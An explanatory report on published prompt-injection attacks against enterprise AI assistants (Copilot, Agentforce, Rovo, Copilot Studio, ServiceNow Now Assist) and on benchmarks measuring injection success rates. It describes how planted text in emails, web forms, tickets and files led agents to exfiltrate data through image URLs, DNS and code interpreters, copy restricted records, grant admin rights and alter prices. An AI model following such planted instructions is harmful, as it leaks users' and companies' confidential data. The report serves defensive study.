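CoSnitch has a CVSS score of 8.8 and SearchLeak has 6.5, although both attacks needed one click and both exposed mail and files. CoSnitch scored higher because Microsoft rated it "high" for confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability (whether an attacker can disrupt the service), but rated SearchLeak as a threat to confidentiality only. A company that ranked the two by score would put CoSnitch, the consumer flaw, first, even though only SearchLeak exposed SharePoint.

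In its entry for CoSnitch, Microsoft marks the flaw as not exploited and credits three finders, including one Microsoft employee and one listed without a company. The entry does not show whether they found it separately. If they did, the flaw was not especially hard to find during those eight months.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose team had found EchoLeak, in September 2025. On December 3, 2026, that team published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up one year later. They began in the same way, with an email that the employee never had to open and that Copilot retrieved while answering a routine question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions stopped none of the three.

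The attacks differed in how the data got out:

- **Images.** The browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's Bing service relayed the data to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this on November 15.
- **Generated files.** Copilot created an Office document or PDF, and Microsoft's background processing of the file sent the data out. Microsoft fixed this on November 11.
- **The code interpreter.** This feature lets Copilot write and run small programs. Microsoft's documentation promised that such programs could not use the network, but the researchers got one to send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this on September 17.

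Employees could not have stopped the files attack by noticing something suspicious and closing the chat. In tests described in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

Only the code interpreter flaw has a confirmed score, which was raised from 7.4 to 8.6. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaw also affected agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools and give the code interpreter.

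Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analyzed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Antipov does not say how much time this saved. If agents make searching for vulnerabilities much easier, vendors will be able to test more of their own features before release, and attackers will be able to test them afterwards.

Cato said it knew of no affected customers. But it cannot see Microsoft's internal logs, so its statement is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statements about EchoLeak and CoSnitch.

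### What left the systems

No published demonstration is known to have taken a real company's HR, finance or legal records. Researchers mostly extracted short, harmless items and then listed what else they could have reached with the same access.

| Case | What the researchers showed or reported leaving | What they described as reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | An API key | Other messages in the victim's private channels |
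| EchoLeak | Sensitive data from Copilot's context | Chats, mail, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint |
| GeminiJack | Search results, in a scenario about budgets | Mail, calendars, documents and other connected sources |
| SearchLeak | The title of an email | Mail, meetings and indexed files, including salary data and earnings reports |
| CoSnitch | An email sender's address and, in an example, a message with a password | Mail, files, calendars and chat history in connected services |
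| ReLeak | Confidential data of an unspecified kind | Whatever the user could read |

An email title can be valuable because some services put sign-in codes there, but it reveals much less than the "employee salary information" and acquisition plans that Varonis lists among the possible consequences of SearchLeak. Varonis likewise mentions a spreadsheet of quarterly finances in its account of CoSnitch, but only to illustrate how an attacker might combine data from several services.

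These lists of reachable data deserve some caution because the companies that published them all sell security products. But the lists follow from how the assistants work, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the methods for sending data out would have worked for an email title but not for a salary.

The amount of data these attacks could extract is a better reason for doubt. Several of the routes carried text inside a web address, which suits short items such as a password or a few figures. Nobody showed that a whole payroll database could be extracted that way, and the assistant would normally have retrieved only some passages of it anyway. The code interpreter may have allowed larger transfers, but the public reports on ReLeak give no quantities.

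It is also hard to know how much weight to give the absence of known victims. Varonis notes that the outgoing requests in CoSnitch looked like those Copilot makes when it summarizes a web page, so a customer's monitoring tools would probably have missed them. Vendors can examine their own records more closely, and Microsoft has said that it found no exploitation of EchoLeak or CoSnitch. Copilot privacy failures can also occur without an attacker. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes a separate bug in which Copilot returned content from users' own confidential messages, which company policy should have kept it from reading.

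### Why fixing one route leaves others

SearchLeak and ReLeak show how a successful fix can leave part of an attack usable. Varonis stresses that SearchLeak needed all three of its weaknesses, so Microsoft could stop it by fixing any one of them. Within months, Cato's researchers were again using Bing to relay data from an image. Antipov calls the two channels similar but notes that only the earlier attack required a click. Microsoft has not said publicly which of SearchLeak's weaknesses it fixed first. If it began with the link, that would explain how a similar relay through Bing could still work once the attacker's text came by email.

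Before SearchLeak, Varonis had found Reprompt, a one-click attack on Copilot Personal that also used a link carrying instructions. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. The researchers then got the same general approach to work in the enterprise search product, despite its additional safeguards, and again in Copilot Personal with CoSnitch.

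New features also add ways for data to leak. Once an assistant can save files, data could leak through the software that processes those files, or through any program the assistant can run. Microsoft had to repair three separate parts of its service to stop the three ReLeak attacks, although they all came in through the same mailbox.

These repairs were worth making because each one ended a working attack, apparently before criminals had used it, and because restrictions on images, links and web requests can block many attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Cato was more critical, saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato is right on one point. Apart from Google's partly described redesign, the fixes that vendors have explained publicly block ways for malicious instructions to get in or for data to get out, but still let the assistant read a stranger's email alongside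 confidential files.

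## Published attacks on agents inside customer, ticket and service systems

Strangers can email an employee uninvited, but companies ask them to write into customer and support systems. Whatever people type into a company's online sales and support forms is copied into a database that its employees use. An assistant working in that database has to read these entries to handle them. Vendors usually call these assistants agents because they also update records and send messages.

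Companies want help with this text because there is so much of it. One sales director at Salesforce, which sells customer databases, says in company material that tens of thousands of people fill out a form on its website every day. The company has about 400 employees to follow up. Even 20,000 forms a day would be 50 per employee, so Salesforce has AI agents handle some of the leads.

Form entries are also harder than emails to recognize as text from outside the company. Software can use the sender's address to mark an email as external, but a form entry becomes one field in a customer record, next to fields that employees filled in. An agent reading the record receives all of them as company data.

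### Two attacks through the same Salesforce form

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Many of its customers also use Web-to-Lead, which turns public web form entries into leads, the records of possible buyers. In September 2025 Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack that began in the form's description field. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), an alert from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, notes that the field accepts up to 42,000 characters, far more than an ordinary inquiry needs. The attacker's text stayed in the lead until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. The agent then followed the instructions in the text and put data from the lead into the web address of an image.

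Like Microsoft, Salesforce relied on a list of approved image addresses to stop this, but one approved domain had expired and nobody had checked whether Salesforce still owned it. The researchers registered the domain and showed lead data arriving in their server logs (Willison, 2025).

Noma reported the flaw, which had a CVSS score of 9.4, on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the expired domain and began enforcing a control called Trusted URLs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. When the Salesforce web app displays an agent's answer, it replaces any web address not on a trusted list with a placeholder. PromptArmor considers this a powerful defense, since many known attacks need the attacker's address to appear in the displayed answer. The control works even when the model has already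 followed a planted instruction.

Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. The two attacks extracted data in similar ways, but ForcedLeak was easier to deliver because the attacker needed only the company's contact form, not an employee's email address.

A year later, another security company, Zenity, used the same form in an attack called SalesBleed, which Poireault (2026) describes in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. An outsider with no Salesforce account submitted a lead containing hidden instructions. When an agent later processed the lead routinely, the instructions led it to look up company names and deal sizes in other records and send them out, without any employee having to click anything.

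The Trusted URLs control should have prevented this, but the researchers bypassed it using DNS, the system computers use to find the numerical address behind a website's name. The lookup reaches a server that the name's owner chooses, so it can carry data even if nobody opens the website. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on August 18, five weeks before Zenity published.

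Capsule Security reported a similar weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry from April, says that text in public forms could make both products send out company data. Both vendors patched their products. The Microsoft flaw is probably the one in MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a CVE entry from January.

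In about a year, researchers reported three attacks that reached Agentforce through public forms. The fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed both addressed how data got out. Salesforce can't block the way in without closing the form, which companies pay for because it collects messages from strangers. A shorter description field would leave less room for hidden text, but it could still hold a one-sentence instruction.

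The agent's broad search is easier to question. An agent that sorts incoming leads needs to read them and perhaps check whether the sender's company is already a customer, but it has much less need to see the size of every other customer's deal.

### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian sells Jira, which tracks tasks and support tickets, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, searches both and any outside services a company connects. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an employee who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide leads Rovo to gather tickets and Confluence documents, add their contents to a web address and open that address. The website's owner can then read the contents in the server logs. If the employee returns to the chat later, they see sensible suggestions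 about the tickets and no sign of the theft.

The Hacker News (2026) has reservations about PromptArmor's description of the attack as zero-click, because the employee uploaded the attacker's text in this demonstration. PromptArmor says the text could also have come from a support ticket, which would remove the upload and make the attack much more like SalesBleed. It didn't publish a test of that version.

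Atlassian lets companies turn off Rovo's web search, but PromptArmor found that the attack worked even with it off. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it the tool that opens web pages, and this tool did not check whether Rovo had composed the address itself. Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* warns that a connected tool may still work when web access is off, but the warning is about connections to other companies' apps. An administrator could read it and still believe that Rovo could not open a stranger's website.

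Varonis found a second attack on Rovo, RovoBlast. It used a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's request already filled in, much as SearchLeak did with Copilot, and it needed only one click. The researchers took Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content containing personal data, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian's Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*. They also asked Rovo what it could read, and it listed Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases and archives as well as Atlassian's own products. Companies can connect more than 50 platforms to Rovo, according to Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026).

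Atlassian fixed the link attack on July 8, 2026 and paid a $6,000 reward for the report. PromptArmor reported the other attack, which uses hidden text in files, on May 23, received a case number two days later and wrote again in June and July. It published on August 5, saying that Atlassian had stopped replying and that Rovo was still vulnerable. That was four weeks after the July fix, so the fix probably did not cover this attack. As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that Atlassian has fixed it, and a company that uses Rovo should assume that it may still be vulnerable.

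Atlassian told SecurityWeek that such attacks affect AI systems across the industry and compared them to phishing. It said that a user has to give Rovo the untrusted content, so customers should verify that the content "comes from a trusted source." It also said it was investing in further protections. Support desk employees can't follow this advice, because they have to open tickets from people they have no reason to trust. The advice is reasonable for a file that somebody downloads, though few people can spot text that an attacker has hidden.

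Some companies may also be exposed without choosing to use Rovo. The Hacker News reports that Atlassian turns it on by default for its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. Administrators can block it app by app, but if a site runs several products in the Jira family, Rovo's chat and search remain available until they block it in all of them.

### A customer who talks to the agent directly

In the attacks on Agentforce and Rovo, an employee's assistant read or received something an outsider had written. Many companies also let customers instruct an agent directly. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) tests this arrangement with a travel-booking agent that the researchers built in Copilot Studio. Customers could use it to book trips, ask about their bookings and change them. The researchers stored the bookings in SharePoint with invented names and card numbers.

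This was direct prompt injection, since the researchers posed as a customer and typed their requests into the chat. It still belongs with the other cases because the agent was permitted to open the SharePoint file and the customer was not. Unlike Ben's assistant, Tenable's agent used the access its builders had given it, which covered every customer's booking.

The researchers gave the agent restrictive instructions and a tool that fetches only one record at a time, but neither safeguard checked whose booking the agent was fetching. When the researchers asked about three bookings, the agent used the tool three times and returned the card details for all three. In another test, the agent changed the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because the permission that let customers change their travel dates also covered the price.

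Tenable reports no response from Microsoft, and it's not obvious what Microsoft should have fixed. The tool did fetch one record at a time. The agent lacked a check, outside the model, that the booking belonged to the person in the chat, and whoever builds the agent has to add that check. Tenable points out that Copilot Studio lets employees with no programming experience build such agents. Those employees may well assume, as the researchers did at first, that a tool for getting one item limits a customer to one item.

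### How ServiceNow's agents find each other

ServiceNow sells software for running a company's service desk, where employees report broken laptops, order equipment and ask for access to systems. Its AI product, Now Assist, comes with ready-made agents for different jobs, and the agents can pass work to one another. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed how text in one ticket could lead agents to use this feature to reach another ticket that the text's author was not allowed to read.

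One agent can call on another only if three conditions hold, and all three hold by default. The language model must support what ServiceNow calls agent discovery, and both models that customers could choose at the time supported it. The agents must belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically puts agents in one team when an administrator makes them available through the same chat assistant. Each agent must also be marked as discoverable, which ServiceNow does when the administrator publishes it.

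If an agent then gets a task it can't finish alone, one component manages the handover and another, the Orchestrator, searches the team for the agent best suited to help. An administrator doesn't have to connect the two agents or approve the pairing. Aaron Costello, who did the research for AppOmni, writes that most users and even administrators don't know these components exist.

Costello's test used two of ServiceNow's own agents. The first reads, sorts and summarizes tickets about technical problems. The second can read, create and update many kinds of record. He made both available only to an administrator. He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and as that user he filed a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description.

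When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, the agent followed the hidden instruction and called the second agent. The second agent read a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout the attack.

No data left the company's system in this test. Approved image addresses, Trusted URLs and a web search setting would have made no difference, because the agent could write to a place inside the system that the attacker could already read. A company that opens its tickets to customers may be giving outsiders the same kind of access.

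### How a harmless agent causes a harmful action

By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the conversation. Here that person was an administrator, so both agents had administrator rights from the beginning, and the second agent's rights were no wider than the first's.

The first agent had the right to change other records on the administrator's behalf but no tool for doing so. Discovery let it ask other agents on its team for help, so the hidden instruction could trigger any of the team's tools on any record the administrator could open. An administrator looking at the first agent alone could fairly conclude that a malicious ticket might at worst end up with a wrong category or a misleading summary.

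This makes it hard to review agents one at a time, because the danger of each agent depends on the most powerful tool in its team. Suppose a company has a team of nine agents that only read and summarize, and it adds a tenth that can send email. The first nine and their permissions have not changed, but planted text that any of them reads can now cause the tenth to send an email.

It also depends on who asks, as it did at Ben's company. A junior technician might not have had access to the restricted ticket, but service desks routinely escalate difficult tickets to senior staff.

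In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role, and to email the contents of records out of a system that could send mail. Gaining the administrator role is worse than reading one ticket, because the attacker can then pass the ordinary access checks without the agent.

### Is it a flaw if the system works as intended?

ServiceNow told AppOmni that these behaviors were intended. It updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly, and neither AppOmni nor The Hacker News reports any change to the defaults. Costello also told The Hacker News that the behavior was expected under certain default settings, but he found the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI".

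ServiceNow is right about each step considered separately. The administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket and change the other one, the first agent was allowed to ask for help, and the second was allowed to give it. Blocking such handovers would break a feature that customers want, since discovery exists to let agents finish tasks that none of them can finish alone.

Customers could also choose whether the agents' tools ran without asking a person first, which AppOmni says the attack requires. AppOmni describes team grouping and discoverability as defaults, but does not say that running unsupervised is one. A company reduces the risk considerably if it makes an employee approve each change or puts agents with powerful tools in a separate team.

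But the answer addresses the individual parts and not their combined result. ServiceNow's own access rules barred the ordinary user from reading the restricted ticket, yet by the end of the test that user was reading it. Nobody at the fictional company had decided to allow this. Slack gave a similar answer in 2024, and a patch followed within the month.

ServiceNow's default settings are the weakest part of its position. An administrator who publishes two agents to the same chat assistant has not clearly asked for them to work together, and AppOmni says the grouping often happens without users realizing it. ServiceNow could have made new agents undiscoverable by default. Some tasks would then fail until an administrator changed the settings, but such failures are easy to notice, unlike a copied ticket. Better documentation helps only the administrators who read it and know which setting to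 look for. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but its main recommendation is to change settings that customers already have.

Costello's next finding was an identity flaw, not a prompt injection. Willing (2026) explains in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* that some ServiceNow integrations used the same secret key for every customer and identified users by email address alone. An outsider with the key could impersonate an administrator and direct an agent to create a new account with full rights. AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the key and removing the ready-made record agent used in the demonstration. ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers.

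### Which records the researchers actually obtained

| Case | What the researchers demonstrated | What they or reporters described as reachable |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, Agentforce | Lead data reaching an outside server | Email addresses, expected sales and older customer records |
| SalesBleed, Agentforce | An attack that requested company names and deal sizes | Accounts, contacts and anything else the agent could query |
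| Hidden text in a file, Rovo | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | Any service connected to Rovo |
| RovoBlast, Rovo | A software key, Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content with personal data | Mail, chat, databases and other connected services |
| Tenable's test, Copilot Studio | Invented card details from three bookings, and a changed price | Other bookings in the same file |
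| AppOmni's test, Now Assist | The contents of one restricted ticket; in other tests, an administrator role and emailed records | Whatever the team's tools and the employee's rights allowed |

The list of records for ForcedLeak comes from SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise*. Researchers carried out all of these demonstrations, and none of the published accounts identifies a company that lost data to an attacker this way.

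Payment data appears only in Tenable's test. The card numbers were fake, but the agent could not distinguish them from real ones, so it would have disclosed real ones just as easily. It is doubtful whether a company would keep card details in a SharePoint file that a chat agent can read. The card industry has strict rules about storing them, and a business that follows those rules would expose much less. Customers giving themselves refunds is perhaps the more realistic risk, since a booking agent has to be able to change bookings.

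RovoBlast comes closest to reaching personnel records. SecurityWeek reports that the SharePoint content included personal data but does not specify whether it belonged to employees or customers. Varonis still advises companies to keep HR, legal and finance material out of Rovo's reach. Nobody has demonstrated stealing legal records through any of these systems. Deal sizes are confidential financial information, and enough of them could reveal a publicly traded company's quarterly sales before the company reports them.

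Sensitive records end up in tickets, as they do in mailboxes and team folders. An employee who can't log in to the payroll site may paste a payslip into a ticket, and another may explain a request for a special chair by describing a back operation. A customer may attach a lawyer's letter to a complaint. Disconnecting the HR database from the assistant does not remove these records from the tickets.

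Vendors are also putting more HR work on the same platforms. Salesforce's new agents include one that answers employees' IT and HR questions and another that handles incoming sales leads (Tredger, 2026, *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption*). No published attack has used a sales lead to reach a personnel record. Whether one could depends on how each customer sets up the two agents, particularly whether the agents can search the same records or pass work to each other.

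## How often injected instructions succeed in tests

Researchers who publish an attack show that it can work, but they rarely report how many attempts failed first. A company choosing an assistant also needs to know how often planted instructions succeed and whether newer models resist them better. Testers measure this with red-team benchmarks, collections of attacks they run against many models under the same conditions.

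### How a benchmark counts an attack

A test case has four parts: a legitimate task, planted content that the agent will read while doing it, a forbidden outcome, and an automatic check for that outcome. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, includes an example from an online marketplace. A user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence, which the agent has to read, misstates the refund policy. When the agent has finished, a program checks the refund in the log of the agent's actions, and the attack counts as successful if the agent paid the $1,074.99 that the buyer wanted.

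The testers also run each task with no planted instructions, to confirm that the agent can complete it. They score the task and the attack separately, because an agent might answer a customer's email correctly and also copy in the attacker. A language model judges outcomes that are harder to check than an amount of money, such as whether an email misleads its reader. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of a sample.

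The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that achieve the injected goal. If 16 of 210 attempts succeed, the rate is 7.6%.

Tests usually measure this rate on tasks where the agent reads the planted text and the text matters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, whereas they pair each attack with a task that gives it a chance to work. In a company, the search step might never retrieve the attacker's email, so a single malicious email is less likely to succeed than the same text in a benchmark.

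The rate also counts every successful attack equally, whether the agent repeated a malicious link or sent out a customer list. It can make an agent that can't finish ordinary tasks look safe, because such an agent often can't finish the attacker's tasks either.

### From 2.4% to 91.4%

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, compares 22 models on office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added planted instructions based on attacks its researchers had found. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) and changing systems without permission. Software checked the outcomes against fixed rules.

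| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
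| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The first 21 models averaged 34.9%, before PromptArmor added Gemini 4 Carbon. The choice of model clearly matters a great deal, although the order near the top is uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon is probably harder to steer than Claude Fable 5.2, because their margins don't overlap, but its margin overlaps with GPT-6 Astra's.

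Injected instructions usually succeeded less often against newer models than against older ones from the same developer. For OpenAI, the success rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and for xAI it fell from 91.4% to 33.3%. But for Moonshot it rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will make its assistant safer.

The benchmark is fairly small. All the published rates are consistent with 210 attempts per model, which probably means 42 cases run five times each. If so, the margins of error may understate the uncertainty, because five runs of one case provide less information than five different cases.

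PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits when companies find these numbers alarming. It advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, which suggests that it looked for attacks that work and that an ordinary malicious email would succeed less often. But its commercial interest probably doesn't explain the gap between 2.4% and 91.4%, since PromptArmor has no obvious reason to favor Google over xAI.

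### What developers report about their own models

AI developers publish their own injection test results in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested both models on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to attack AI agents. The two models' rates differ widely across these two tests and FrontierBreach.

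| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| FrontierBreach, per attempt | 33.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on all three tests, so it is very likely harder to steer. But injections succeeded about 36 times as often on FrontierBreach as on OpenAI's internal test. Both rates depend on the attacks and tasks that the testers chose, so neither is the model's true rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly says that the earlier model's figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

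The improvement is also largest on OpenAI's own test, where the rate fell by a factor of 18, compared with three or four on the other two. OpenAI uses the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in its training and in that test, so the model may have become especially good at resisting attacks in GPT-Red's style.

OpenAI used to publish results from a test called Connectors, whose name suggests that it was the most relevant to enterprise assistants. It stopped using the test because recent models all score too close to perfect for the results to show which is better. PromptArmor's attacks still succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 7.6% of attempts, so a near-perfect score on an old test doesn't mean that developers have solved prompt injection.

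Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic later said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. VentureBeat found no injection figure published by Google for its Gemini 3 models.

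### Results for customer, finance, legal and HR systems

An overall success rate can hide large differences between kinds of work. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from several universities and the security company Virtue AI, presents a benchmark that covers 14 fields, including customer records, finance and law. It includes working imitations of more than 50 environments, among them Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. After each attack, a program inspects the imitation system, for example to see whether the data reached the attacker's account, which gives stronger evidence than the agent's own report of what it did.

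An AI attacker refined each attack in up to ten rounds against an agent running GPT-5.1, and the same attacks were then run against other agents. The table shows results from the 1,998 tests in which an honest user made a legitimate request and a third party interfered. It lists both the model and the agent software, which gives the model its tools and carries out its requests.

| Model and agent software | All 14 fields | Office work | Customer records | Finance | Legal |
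|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 17.7% | 42.4% | 32.4% | 15.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 25.2% | 35.8% | 40.6% | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 35.6% | 26.1% | 50.9% | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 46.7% | 63.1% | 66.4% | 40.4% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 55.7% | 65.9% | 69.9% | 60.0% | 56.3% |

The two rows for GPT-5.2 show that the surrounding software can affect how often attacks succeed. Replacing OpenAI's software with OpenClaw reduced the attack success rate on office work from 63.1% to 26.1%, but made almost no difference on legal tasks. A model's rate in one product may therefore not reliably predict its rate in another.

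Success rates were often lower for finance than for customer records. Chen and colleagues found communication tools such as Gmail and calendars especially vulnerable, and they think agents are more careful with services like PayPal because money is obviously sensitive. However, the 14 fields don't include HR, and the finance results may not apply to a company's payroll because the platform's financial services include PayPal and the brokerage Robinhood.

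The overall figures also include tests in which the attacker had altered a tool's description or the instructions for one of the agent's skills, which a malicious email could not do. When the attacker could only plant text in the environment, such as in a message or document, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 19.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are better estimates for most of the attacks described earlier, though Gemini's would still be very high for an assistant that reads everyone's email.

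When asked directly to pursue the same harmful goals, nearly all the agents refused. So they could often recognize the goals as harmful, but failed to do so when planted content led them to pursue those goals during another task.

One agent in this benchmark looks safe because it is incapable. Attacks on the agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded in only 9.3% of tests with customer records, but the agent completed 4.2% of the ordinary tasks in that field.

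*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) provides the most useful figures for HR systems. Dingeto and Leeney work at StackOne, which sells software for connecting agents to business systems. The paper's 215 scenarios cover 24 systems, including BambooHR, which holds personnel records, and Greenhouse, which handles job applications. An AI attacker writes new text for each attempt and gets up to five tries, with feedback after each failure.

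The success rate of injected instructions ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the scenarios with BambooHR, it ranged from 42% to 100% across six models from OpenAI and Google, though there were only 12 of these scenarios.

Dingeto and Leeney warn that their absolute rates are too high to represent attacks in general. They started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those that had worked at least once against another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They also counted partial successes. The comparison between models is more reliable. Haiku's rate was 47 percentage points higher than Sonnet's, which shows that models from one company can differ widely.

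Employees might reduce the risk by setting explicit limits in their requests. When a request set such a limit, such as changing only a ticket's description, attacks that tried to make the agent exceed it succeeded at most 2% of the time. The successful attacks mostly exploited details the user had left open, such as who should receive a message.

The models in both benchmarks are older than the best ones in FrontierBreach. Google's models had the highest attack success rates in May and June 2026 and the lowest in November. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but the earlier rankings are out of date.

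### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker can send more than one message. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten attempts, this probability is substantial even at the lower success rates from FrontierBreach.

| Model and rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts |
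|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.4% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 10.0% | 65% |

Real attempts are not independent, however. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would be five successes in 210 attempts. Those could be five different cases that each worked once, or one case that worked all five times while the other 41 never did. If it was one case, an attacker repeating any of the other 41 would keep failing, and one using the case that worked would succeed on the first try. The average chance of success after ten tries at the same case would then still be 2.4%, not 22%.

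In Dingeto and Leeney's sample of 96 scenarios, a single injection attempt succeeded 55% of the time. With three attempts, at least one succeeded in 69% of scenarios when the researchers replayed the same text, and in 77% when the attacker rewrote its text after each failure. Both figures are below the roughly 91% expected if attempts were independent. The sample was too small to be sure that rewriting helped.

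The figures for ten attempts are therefore probably too high for someone who keeps sending the same message to the same assistant. But attackers who adapt do better than fixed tests suggest. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate for all three weeks, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks.

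An attacker can also target many people once instead of one person many times. If an outsider sends one message to each of a company's 900 employees, and each message has a 2.4% chance of success, an average of about 22 would succeed. This average holds whether or not the attempts are independent, but if they are closely linked, the actual number could be zero or several hundred. The calculation also assumes that every assistant reads its message and that no mail filter flags 900 similar emails, so a real campaign would probably do worse.

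A single email can produce several attempts, because it stays in the mailbox and the assistant may retrieve it each time the employee asks about a related subject.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers train models on the kind of attack they want them to resist. Google DeepMind (2025) describes using an automated attacker to write realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, then training Gemini on a large set of these cases to ignore the planted instruction and do what the user had asked. The company calls this "model hardening" and says it lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks.

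GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to attack other models, found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for successful attacks and trains its main models to resist them while still completing legitimate work, so a stronger attacker produces more useful training cases.

This training probably explains much of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but the two models differ in other ways, so its exact effect is unclear. The drop on FrontierBreach is encouraging because PromptArmor, not OpenAI, chose those attacks.

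A model also has to learn which decisions a text's author is allowed to influence. That depends on the user's request and the company's rules, and a developer can't anticipate every combination.

### Screening text before the model reads it

An input classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller, that examines incoming text and blocks or removes anything it identifies as an injection. Google uses such classifiers with Gemini, along with adversarial training, removal of suspicious links and requests for user confirmation. Google says it continually collects new attacks from its own staff and outside researchers to keep these defenses current.

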